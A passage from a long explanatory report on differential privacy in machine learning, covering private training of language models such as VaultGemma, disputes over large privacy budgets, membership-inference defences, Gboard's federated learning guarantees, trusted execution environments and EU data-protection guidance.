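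With privacy, the best model for a given amount of computing is also much smaller, with about 100 million parameters at 10²² operations, compared with 10 billion without privacy. Most of the computing goes into larger batches, which dilute the noise. A common rule for ordinary training is 20 tokens of text per parameter, but for ε between 1 and 10 the best number is usually between 1,000 and 100,000. Training with the right combination of model size, batch size and number of steps needed 5 to 100 times less computing than training with the standard settings for similar results.

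Training a private model with a billion parameters under the best conditions would take text from about a billion people, an ε of around 10 and 10²³ operations. Few federated projects could collect that much data. Projects can fine-tune a public model instead, but McKenna and colleagues didn't test how their scaling laws apply to fine-tuning.

Even a weak privacy guarantee can still require substantial changes to training. At ε = 1,000, which gives no meaningful formal protection against membership inference, the best ratio of text to parameters was closer to the best ratio at ε = 1 than to the one for ordinary training.

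### A language model trained entirely with noise

VaultGemma, which Google released in 2025, was the largest openly available language model trained with differential privacy from the start. Google trained the 1-billion-parameter model on pooled data rather than through federated learning. In *VaultGemma*, Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025) report an ε of at most 2 and a δ of at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰.

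Training ran for 100,000 steps, each using about 518,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens. This came to about 53,000 tokens per parameter, well within the range that McKenna and colleagues recommend. Because the batches were so large, the noise in each parameter's average gradient was only about a millionth of the clipping limit.

To test for memorisation, Sinha and colleagues took about a million passages from the training data, gave the model 50 tokens of each and compared its output with the next 50. They found no exact matches and no near matches (those differing by up to 10%). All the earlier Gemma models they tested, which Google had trained without differential privacy, reproduced some passages. The test does not measure vulnerability to membership inference, and it would not detect memorised facts that the model expresses in different words.

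The privacy guarantee applies to one sequence of 1,024 tokens, not one person or document. A long document fills several sequences, and some documents appeared up to seven times in the training data. Text in seven sequences has a guarantee of only ε = 14 with a δ of about 0.001, by the group rule given earlier. A person whose name appears on hundreds of web pages has practically no formal protection.

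These are the scores, in per cent, on three standard tests:

| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B, no noise | GPT-2 1.5B, from 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy science questions (ARC-E) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| Choosing a plausible continuation (HellaSwag) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| General knowledge (TriviaQA) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Sinha and colleagues conclude that private training produces models about as useful as non-private models from roughly five years earlier. VaultGemma used the data and methods of Gemma 2, so part of the gap between it and Gemma 3 may come from Gemma 3's newer design and training methods.

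Privacy also greatly reduces accuracy on images. Cyffers (2025), in *Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy*, cites ImageNet accuracies of about 90% for the best ordinary models and 39.2% for a fully private one with ε = 8. Private models often do better when they are first trained on public images, but Cyffers warns that these images sometimes overlap with the supposedly private data, which makes both the accuracy and the ε look better than they are.

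### Rare facts suffer most

Differential privacy limits how much a model can learn from any one contributor, so it should affect rare information more than common patterns. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) tested this with facts in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*. They fine-tuned GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles, including some about AI products that didn't exist when GPT-J was trained. They then prompted the model to write articles on the same topics and used a second model to check each claim against the original article.

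| Training | Supported claims, AI articles | Supported claims, science articles |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 32.9% | 52.1% |
| Fine-tuned without noise | 37.7% | 56.1% |
| Fine-tuned with ε = 16 | 33.8% | 53.6% |
| Fine-tuned with ε = 8 | 31.6% | 53.5% |

Fine-tuning at ε = 8 seems to have taught the models no new facts about AI topics. They made up something else in place of the facts they hadn't learned. In another experiment, private models learned a fact only if it occurred several times in the training data. With stricter privacy, they didn't learn it even at the highest frequencies tested.

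The differences are modest, and the one for AI articles at ε = 16 was not statistically significant. The automatic checker also often disagreed with human reviewers, but the reviewers found a similar pattern. Among the better articles about AI, they judged 54% of claims to be supported without noise and 32% with noise at ε = 16.

Private models often had lower perplexity, a standard quality measure, even when they got more facts wrong. Lower perplexity means that a model assigns higher probability to real text. A hospital that checks only perplexity could overlook these errors.

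Ramesh and colleagues studied facts rather than groups of patients, but the same mechanism could affect people. In the earlier example of the rare bone disease, enough noise would keep the model from memorising the only X-ray, but the next patient with the disease might then get a wrong diagnosis. Noise may therefore make the model least accurate for some of the people whose privacy it protects most.

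### The dispute over large ε

Small values of ε require so much noise that many companies use larger ones. *Reconciling Privacy and Explainability in High-Stakes* (2024) follows a guide from Google researchers, who call ε up to 1 strong protection and ε up to 10 a practical compromise. The paper excludes values above 10 as too vulnerable.

Critics point out that the formal limit guarantees very little at the upper end of this range, where an undecided attacker can become almost certain without exceeding it. *A Consensus Privacy Metrics Framework for Synthetic Data* (2025) quotes Dwork and colleagues' warning that reasoning about what differential privacy means "becomes unsound when ε is large". It also raises the concern that organisations will use the differential privacy label to suggest a guarantee they don't have.

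The main counterargument is that real attackers know much less than the proof assumes. In *Why Does Differential Privacy with Large Epsilon Defend Against Practical Membership Inference*, Lowy, Li and colleagues (2024) consider an attacker who has a list of 2n people and knows that a random half of them are in the dataset, but not which half. The attacker's uncertainty about who else is in the dataset acts as extra noise. They define "practical membership privacy" with the same inequality as differential privacy, except that the probabilities also cover the random choice of people.

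The practical ε can be much lower than the formal ε. In one example, a procedure that chooses randomly from a list of options has a formal ε of 7.5 but a practical ε of only 0.1, so no attacker of this kind could be right more than 52.5% of the time.

However, the reduction by a factor of 75 applies only to certain datasets. It shrinks when people differ more from one another, because outliers are easier to recognise. The people who most need protection therefore benefit least. The procedure in that example is also much simpler than training a neural network over many rounds. In federated learning, colluding clients may know a large part of the training data, which makes them more like the attacker in the original definition.

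Cyffers defends large values of ε with a different example. Suppose people report their favourite emoji from a list of 3,790, and the procedure returns the true answer 75% of the time and a random other one otherwise. Its ε is 9.3, while the survey with coin flips also gives a truthful answer 75% of the time but has an ε of only 1.1. The higher ε reflects a real difference in how much an observer learns, because an answer raises their certainty from 0.03% to 75% in the emoji survey, but only from 50% to 75% in the coin survey.

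Cyffers's broader point is more convincing. Deciding what level of risk is acceptable is hard under any measure of privacy, so giving up ε doesn't solve that problem. A measure based on known attacks can also become outdated as soon as someone invents a better attack.

Earlier experiments gave less support for using a large ε. *Stolen Memories* (2019) concluded from attacks on private models that engineers can't take the practical benefits of a large ε for granted. *An Overview of Privacy in Machine Learning* (2020) describes a study by Jayaraman and Evans in which settings that reduced accuracy only slightly gave little effective privacy.

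The newer results suggest that both sides are partly right. In Andrew and colleagues' audit, the estimated privacy loss to someone with the final model was only 1.2, although the proved ε was 100. In the NIST exercise, an attacker picked out four of 13 members at ε = 200. The first model had hundreds of thousands of clients who each took part once, while the second was trained for 100 passes over a small dataset. Because a large ε can stop known attacks in one project but not in another, engineers who rely on it need to test their own system under realistic conditions.

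There is still no standard way to choose ε. *Setting the Privacy Budget in Differential Privacy by Bounding Adversaries' Odds* (Pathiraja and Reiter, 2026) proposes deciding how confident an attacker may become and deriving ε from that limit. Suppose an insurer thinks there is a 1% chance that a customer was in a cancer study, and the hospital wants to keep that estimate from rising above 10%. The odds may then rise from 1:99 to 1:9, a factor of 11. If δ is left out, the basic bound gives an ε of ln 11, or about 2.4.

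### Defences without a formal guarantee

Engineers can also try to make attacks harder without a formal privacy guarantee. Regularisation discourages a model from fitting its training data too closely, and early stopping ends training before the fit becomes too close. Bai and colleagues' survey of federated learning also lists anomaly detection and partial sharing, where clients send only part of each update. Such methods may reduce accuracy less than noise does, but only experiments can show whether they work.

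Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, argue that the usual experiments are flawed because they measure an attack's TPR, the share of all members it finds, which reveals little about the most exposed person. A "defence" that published one person's membership and protected everyone else would pass a test with 50,000 people, because the leak would raise the attack's TPR by at most 0.002 percentage points.

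This problem is milder in real models. Aerni and colleagues used 20,000 models trained on different halves of CIFAR-10 to calculate how exposed each photo was. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, LiRA found about 4% of members overall but identified the most exposed photo 99.9% of the time. The most exposed photos had wrong labels or showed something unusual, such as a boat on land.

They then tested five defences on 500 canaries that imitated these vulnerable photos, and adapted the attacks to each defence:

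- **RelaxLoss** reverses training whenever the loss falls below a set level, which has a similar aim to early stopping. **HAMP** combines regularisation with randomised confidence scores. With mislabelled photos as canaries, attacks on these two had a TPR of at least about 30%. HAMP had looked safer because it hid the confidence scores that LiRA relies on, but an attack that used only the predicted labels got around this.
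- **Training on synthetic images** from a model that had seen the real ones looked like one of the safest defences on average. For mislabelled photos, the TPR was 72%.
- **Self-supervised learning** first trains most of the network without labels, so wrong labels had little effect. Unusual images from another collection did, with a TPR of up to 65% for an attacker who had the model's parameters.
- **SELENA** trains several models on different parts of the data, and a final model learns about each photo only from models that never saw it. But those models may have seen a near-copy. For mislabelled photos that could have a duplicate in the training data, the TPR was 53%.

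All these rates are for a false positive rate of 0.1%. Aerni and colleagues found mislabelled or ambiguous photos with near-copies in CIFAR-10, although SELENA's designers had suggested that such duplicates were unlikely in practice.

For comparison, they trained models with DP-SGD, which clips each record's gradient and adds noise. They used so little noise that ε was above 3,000, which gives practically no formal privacy guarantee. Even so, the model was slightly more accurate than the one trained with HAMP, the best of the five defences, and attacks on its most exposed records succeeded a tenth as often. Another version reached 91% accuracy with an ε above 100 million and still protected these records at least 5.5 times as well as the defences of similar accuracy.

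This supports the view that noise can help even when ε is very large. However, Aerni and colleagues used only one dataset, and they knew of no attack designed for DP-SGD that worked better than LiRA on a finished model.

Nobody has proved the most common ciphers secure, and people who prefer defences without a proof can cite them as a precedent. Aerni and colleagues accept this comparison in principle. But those ciphers have survived years of determined attacks, while all five of these defences failed once someone tested them on the right records.

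DP-SGD also had to trade accuracy against privacy. Two of the five defences reached 92–93% accuracy, slightly more than the best DP-SGD model. When Aerni and colleagues reduced the noise further to reach about 92%, DP-SGD no longer gave the most exposed records reasonable protection. This fits Feldman's argument that the last few points of accuracy may depend on memorising rare examples.

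## Evidence from deployed systems

Gboard, Google's phone keyboard, is probably the best-documented deployed use of federated learning. Google has published differential privacy guarantees for many of Gboard's models and explained which ones use secure aggregation. Its papers also show which of the two protections engineers chose first when they couldn't easily combine them.

### Gboard's published guarantees

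In 2022 Google launched a next-word model for Spanish speakers in Spain with a differential privacy guarantee of ε = 8.9 and δ = 10⁻¹⁰. *Advances in private training for production on-device language models* (Xu and Zhang, 2024) reports that it was the first production neural network trained directly on user data to have a formal guarantee of this kind. A year later, more than 20 Gboard language models had such guarantees, and *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes how Google trained them.

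The models are small, with 2.4 to 6.4 million parameters, and suggest the next word or rank the words a user may be trying to type. In each round, the server collected clipped updates from at least 6,500 phones and added correlated noise with DP-FTRL.

All the models in the live tests had a noise multiplier of 7, but their guarantees ranged from ρ = 0.25 to ρ = 1.86, mainly because of differences in how often the same phone could take part. A timer kept each phone from rejoining for two to six days, but training for a language with few users soon has to reuse the same phones.

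| Next-word model | Estimated phones | Rounds | Most rounds one phone could join | ρ | ε at δ = 10⁻¹⁰ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, United States | 15 million | 1,360 | 2 | 0.25 | 4.49 |
| Spanish, Spain | 4.2 million | 1,900 | 3 | 0.35 | 5.37 |
| Portuguese, Portugal | 0.83 million | 530 | 8 | 1.86 | 13.69 |

Training the model for Portugal took about 3.4 million contributions (530 × 6,500). If these had been spread equally, each phone would still have contributed about four times, and the guarantee had to allow for eight.

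Brazil has about 20 times as many Gboard phones as Portugal. In 2024 Google launched a Portuguese-language model in Brazil with ε = 0.994. Each training round used more than 12,000 phones, and no phone could join more than two of the 2,000 rounds. Ignoring δ, an attacker who initially saw a 50% chance that a particular Brazilian phone took part in training could become at most 73% certain that it did. For a phone in Portugal, the limit is 99.9999%. Real attacks would probably fall well short of either limit, but users in Portugal have almost no formal protection against stronger attacks.

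The noise had little effect on everyday use. Users picked suggestions from a US English model trained with noise 0.4% less often than from an earlier model trained without it, while the noisy model's accuracy was 0.1% higher. In five European markets, neural networks trained with noise replaced simpler models based on counts of word sequences, and users picked suggestions 3% to 8% more often. These comparisons probably understate the harm from noise, because Google also pretrained the new models on public web text, and a pretrained model without noise might have done better.

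The guarantee protects one device, so someone who types on two phones has weaker protection. It covers a single training run, but not the runs engineers used to tune the settings or their choice of a final version after live tests. It also doesn't cover people's writing in the public web text.

### Where Google used secure aggregation

Only two of the language models that Xu and colleagues describe also used secure aggregation, one for US English and one for Spanish in Spain. Phones clipped and rounded their updates, the protocol added them up, and the server then added the noise, so the server could see the exact sum. Training with secure aggregation was notably slower, which made it hard to reach the large cohorts that a strong guarantee needs.

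A Google white paper, *Private Federated Learning in Gboard* (2023), explains why differential privacy came first for language models. Far more people can attack a released model than can reach Google's server, and the server already had strict internal controls. (The white paper says that the US English model also used noise from the phones, whereas Xu and colleagues describe only noise from the server.)

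Another Gboard model decides when to correct a word as the user types. Google launched it for English with secure aggregation, but the white paper mentions no differential privacy for this model, saying only that Google gave priority to models with sensitive content. A small yes-or-no classifier probably can't store many phrases, but that is not a guarantee.

Google trained Smart Text Selection, an Android feature that predicts which text a user wants to select, using secure aggregation and noise added on the phones. Hartmann and Kairouz (2023), in *Distributed differential privacy for federated learning*, report that ε was "in the hundreds", so the formal privacy guarantee is very weak. They therefore tested memorisation by planting secrets in the training data and checking whether the model ranked them near the top among possible alternatives, as it would if it had memorised them.

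Both groups used secure aggregation, but the comparison group had no added noise, so the improvement must have come from the noise. Adding even a little more than doubled the rank number of the relevant secrets, meaning that the model ranked them as less likely. However, Hartmann and Kairouz don't give the ranks themselves, and a secret that moved from second place to fifth would still be badly exposed.

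Google couldn't easily get a lower ε when the phones added the noise. According to Daly and colleagues' 2024 review, the system couldn't choose phones at random, which ruled out amplification by sampling. Correlated noise was also hard to produce on phones because it depends on the noise from earlier rounds.

| Models | Secure aggregation | Who added the noise | Published guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
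| Most Gboard language models, 2023 | No | Server | ρ from 0.32 to 1.86 |
| Next-word models for US English and Spanish in Spain, 2023 | Yes | Server | ρ = 0.25 and 0.52 |
| Gboard's correction trigger for English | Yes | No noise reported | None |
| Smart Text Selection | Yes | Phones, in small shares | ε in the hundreds |

### What outsiders had to take on trust

Xu and colleagues state that their guarantee depends on the service provider adding the noise correctly. Google published the core code, but nobody outside the company could check that its servers were running it. A determined phone owner could at most inspect the software on the phone to see whether it used secure aggregation.

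Where a model had no secure aggregation, only Google's internal rules kept its staff from reading individual updates. The white paper lists access controls, code reviews and a requirement that several people approve sensitive actions. It also says that the service neither logged individual updates nor gave anyone access to them. These precautions are sensible, but users could not verify them.

Secure aggregation reduced this reliance on Google but did not remove it. Hartmann and Kairouz acknowledge that a malicious server could still bypass the protocol by tampering with the key exchange or adding fake clients.

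Takagi and Hasegawa (2025), in *Securing Private Federated Learning in a Malicious Setting*, point out a further problem with correlated noise. A server that doesn't generate the noise but can choose who takes part could repeat a round with fake clients whose updates it knows, work out the noise, and use the correlation to remove noise from earlier rounds. Takagi and Hasegawa, who work at the Japanese internet company LY Corporation, propose that randomly chosen clients check each step. They calculate that the probability of a server cheating undetected could then be, for example, one in 100 million.

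### Training inside protected hardware

*Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes Google's newer system, in which phones upload encrypted training data. Google's servers can process this data only inside trusted execution environments (TEEs), whose memory the operator can't read. A TEE can also produce an attestation, a signed report that identifies the code it is running.

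The system works as follows:

1. Google writes the training program and publishes it in a public log, along with the software that will run it.
2. A key service, which itself runs in TEEs, creates an encryption key. Before using the key, the phone checks that the log contains both the service's software and the access policy, which lists the programs that may process the data.
3. The phone encrypts its training data, ties it to that policy and uploads it.
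4. When training starts, a TEE requests the decryption key. The key service releases it only if the attestation matches the policy.
5. The program trains the model inside the TEEs and adds noise before it releases any version.

The public log stops Google from showing auditors one policy and phones another. Anyone can read the program in a policy and check how it limits the privacy loss. In a sample policy in the paper, the program stops with an error if ρ would exceed 0.58.

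In this system, a trusted execution environment (TEE) now does the job of secure aggregation. The system still uses differential privacy because the finished model leaves the TEE and is sent to millions of phones, and the TEE can't limit what those copies reveal.

*Confidential Federated Computations* (2024), which introduced Google's design based on trusted execution environments (TEEs), gives two main reasons for abandoning cryptographic aggregation. Adding noise on phones produced less accurate models than the best methods for adding it on a server, and fake clients remained a major problem. Inside a TEE, the program adds all the noise to the total, so fake clients can't remove any of it.

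The program also needs protection against restarts. If it crashes and the operator restarts it from an old backup, it might release a second version of the same round with fresh noise, and averaging the two versions would cancel some of the noise. The key service therefore records the last release. A program that releases a model every ten rounds and fails in round 206 can resume from the state saved after any of rounds 200 to 205, but not from an earlier one.

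*Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) explains that the key service protects this record by keeping it and the decryption keys together in the memory of several TEEs, so wiping the record also destroys the keys. The drawback is that a large enough failure would make the uploaded data unreadable.

Google had already used TEEs to find words missing from Gboard's dictionaries. Google Research's *Discovering new words with confidential federated analytics* reports that the system found 3,600 Indonesian words in two days. The system guarantees ε = ln 3 per device per week, the same ε as in the coin-flip survey. If a phone contributes every week for four weeks, adding the weekly values gives a limit of ε = 4 ln 3, or about 4.4.

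Under the original definition of federated learning, raw data never leaves the phone. In 2024, Google's researchers proposed a definition based on who controls the data and what others can do with it. This is a reasonable way to think about privacy, but an intruder who defeats the trusted execution environments (TEEs) could get the training data itself, whereas one who defeated the old system would get model updates and might recover some text from them.

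### Why better scheduling reduces the noise

The more rounds a phone joins, the more noise it takes to hide its influence. In the old system, some phones were available far more often than others, and the privacy guarantee had to cover the most frequent participation the timer allowed. The new system collects all the data before training starts, so the program can spread the contributions evenly.

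Daly and colleagues compared the two systems for an English model after 5,000 rounds of 6,500 contributions each, or 32.5 million in total. The new system had 11.8 million uploads, so it had to use each upload 2.75 times on average.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Most rounds one phone could join | 8 | 3 |
| Minimum gap between a phone's contributions, in rounds | 561 | 1,822 |
| Noise multiplier needed for ρ = 0.232 | 9.54 | 5.16 |

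With independent noise in each round, ρ would be proportional to the number of rounds a phone joins, so going from eight rounds to three would reduce the noise by a factor of √(8/3), or 1.63. The actual factor was 1.85, probably because correlated-noise methods also need less noise when a phone's contributions are further apart. These methods spread each contribution over later rounds with decreasing weight, so contributions made close together overlap and need more noise to hide them.

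A fixed schedule also lets engineers tailor the noise to it. *A Hassle-free Algorithm for Private Learning in Practice* (2024) tested this on Stack Overflow posts with ε = 2, where each user could take part six times, at least 342 rounds apart. The model predicted 22.4% of words correctly with noise designed for a single participation, and 23.1% with the same kind of noise designed for the actual schedule.

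The new system also reaches more people. When Google trained a Japanese model on the old system for 38 days, 35.5 million phones were available at some point, but 8.5 million contributed. Of the rest, 20.5 million never received a task and 6.5 million received one but didn't complete it. The new system collected 17.8 million uploads in about six days and used them all. Both versions trained for 3,000 rounds of 6,500 contributions, so the average number of contributions per participating phone fell from 2.3 to 1.1.

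### The live test

Google then tested English models from the new system on Gboard users, with 3.5 million devices in each arm of the experiment. The existing production model had ρ = 0.641 and the best new one had ρ = 0.215. Typing speed and the share of words that users modified did not change meaningfully. Training took three weeks instead of two months.

At δ = 10⁻¹⁰, the formula given earlier converts these values of ρ to an ε of about 8.3 for the old model and 4.7 for the new one. The tighter conversion that Xu and colleagues used would give about 7.5 and 4.1. The new guarantee is a clear improvement but not strong protection, because even at an ε of 4.1 an undecided attacker could become about 98% certain.

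Daly and colleagues calculated the 0.641 figure as if the old model had used the same noise method as the new one, so the gain doesn't come from switching methods. But Gboard's Brazilian model had a stronger guarantee than 0.215, with a ρ of only 0.0144, and the US English model from 2023 already had ρ = 0.25 after fewer rounds. The new system's main advantage is that outsiders can check how Google arrives at its guarantee.

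The live test measured how well people could type but did not measure how much the model leaked about its training data. Noise should affect rare words most, so an average over 3.5 million devices could also hide worse results for people who use them.

Years of use without a known attack don't prove that the models are safe. Someone who has copied a keyboard model from a phone can run membership inference on their own computer, where Google can't detect it and the people in the training data wouldn't notice. A successful attacker might also have good reasons to keep quiet. The lack of reports could mean that attacks fail, that nobody has tried them, or that nobody has disclosed a successful one.

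### Limits of the new system

So far, Google has used the new system for models with up to 10 million parameters, which is enough for a keyboard but far fewer than a chatbot has. Daly and colleagues expect that much larger models may need TEEs with graphics processors and faster connections between machines.

A more serious limit is that TEEs can leak information through side channels. The operator can't read the memory, but it may be able to observe a program's running time, which parts of memory it uses or the sizes of encrypted messages. Cheu and colleagues say their system doesn't yet protect against such leaks, and they assume that the hardware's manufacturer doesn't collude with the service provider.

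Independent research suggests that these concerns are real. Google's system uses two TEE technologies, AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX. *SEV-Step* (2023) showed that an attacker who controls the host machine can reliably interrupt an SEV-SNP system after each instruction, which makes many side-channel attacks easier. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack that extracts a root secret from one generation of AMD server chips. The chips use this secret to derive the keys that sign their attestations, so an attacker who has it might be able to forge attestations for code that isn't running. The risk to Google's system depends on which chips it uses and how well it isolates them. Differential privacy can't protect the data from such an attacker, who would get it before the program adds noise.

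Google can also keep part of the program secret by loading private code at run time to process each user's data before training. In principle, this doesn't weaken the differential privacy guarantee. If the code handles one user at a time and the public program then clips the result, no user can influence the model by more than the clipping limit. But outsiders can't see what the private code extracts from each user's data, and the code could leak information through a side channel, for instance by running longer for some users than for others.

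The operator can still see which encrypted uploads the program uses in each round. This rules out amplification by sampling, so hiding the selection could improve the privacy guarantee without extra noise. The key service deletes the keys after the uploads expire, but outsiders can't verify that it does so on time.

*How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025) describes the overall change as a shift of trust from the server's operator to the hardware and to code that others can audit. This helps users only if someone audits the code. A phone can check automatically that a program is in the public log, but only an expert can judge whether the program limits the privacy loss. Daly and colleagues explain how outsiders could do this, but they don't report that anyone has.

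### Other companies, hospitals and banks

Meta's federated learning system, Papaya, also uses TEEs, but only to add up updates that phones compute from their own data. Raw data stays on the phone, as in Google's old system, and a server-side TEE replaces the cryptographic protocol. Phones send their updates when they are ready instead of waiting for one another.

Apple has used federated learning for speech recognition in Siri and for its QuickType keyboard. Daly and colleagues' 2024 review also cites an Apple design in which several servers combine the updates and privacy depends on those servers not colluding. Google's overviews give no ε for Apple's or Meta's models. The overviews show that large companies protect individual updates in different ways, but not whose released models are safest.

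Hospitals have used federated learning to outline brain tumours in scans, and banks have used it to detect payment fraud. Intel's OpenFL, one of the tools for such groups, can use trusted execution environments (TEEs) at each institution to keep the model's design secret and stop participants from tampering with the training. These protections do not limit what the finished model reveals about a patient.

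The two gene-activity research projects described earlier use secure aggregation without differential privacy, probably because neither had anything like Gboard's millions of contributors to dilute the noise. A hospital group that can't accept the accuracy lost to noise has to rely on attack tests, restrict who gets the model, or find more data. Google had plenty of phones but left noise out of its correction trigger because it considered other models more sensitive.

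### Official guidance

NIST's *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Special Publication 800-226, 2025) advises against judging a guarantee by ε alone. Evaluators should also consider the unit of privacy, whom people must trust, and whether the software works as intended. For example, models from Gboard's old and new systems could have the same ε and protect the same unit, one device, but only the new system lets outsiders check where the noise comes from.

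The UK Responsible Technology Adoption Unit's *Data protection considerations for implementing federated learning* (2024) warns that federated learning "does not prevent personal information from being shared through the output", meaning the finished model. It suggests combining federated learning with methods such as differential privacy.

*TechDispatch Federated Learning* (2025), the EU briefing from the EDPS cited at the beginning, calls for separate assessments of the updates that clients exchange and of the final model. It lists secure aggregation, TEEs and differential privacy as possible safeguards and warns that none is sufficient alone. The briefing is not a formal policy position. On when a model is anonymous, it refers readers to an opinion by the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities.

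In Opinion 28/2024, the EDPB concluded that a model trained on personal data isn't automatically anonymous. It counts as anonymous only if the likelihood that someone could extract personal data about people in the training set directly from the model is insignificant, and so is the likelihood of obtaining such data through queries, even by accident. Both assessments take into account all the means that someone is reasonably likely to use.

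Secure aggregation alone does little to meet these tests because they concern the finished model. Differential privacy is much more relevant, but the EDPB set no value of ε below which a model counts as anonymous. A company would still have to explain why its guarantee is strong enough and test the model against current attacks.

EU law has since moved towards considering who holds data when deciding whether it is personal. In September 2025, the Court of Justice ruled in *EDPS v SRB* that data with names replaced by codes isn't necessarily personal data for every recipient. Two months later, the European Commission proposed adding a similar principle to the General Data Protection Regulation. This principle could matter for a model that stays within one hospital group. It would probably matter less for a keyboard model on millions of phones, because some of the people who can copy the model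 may also have the skill and data to attack it.
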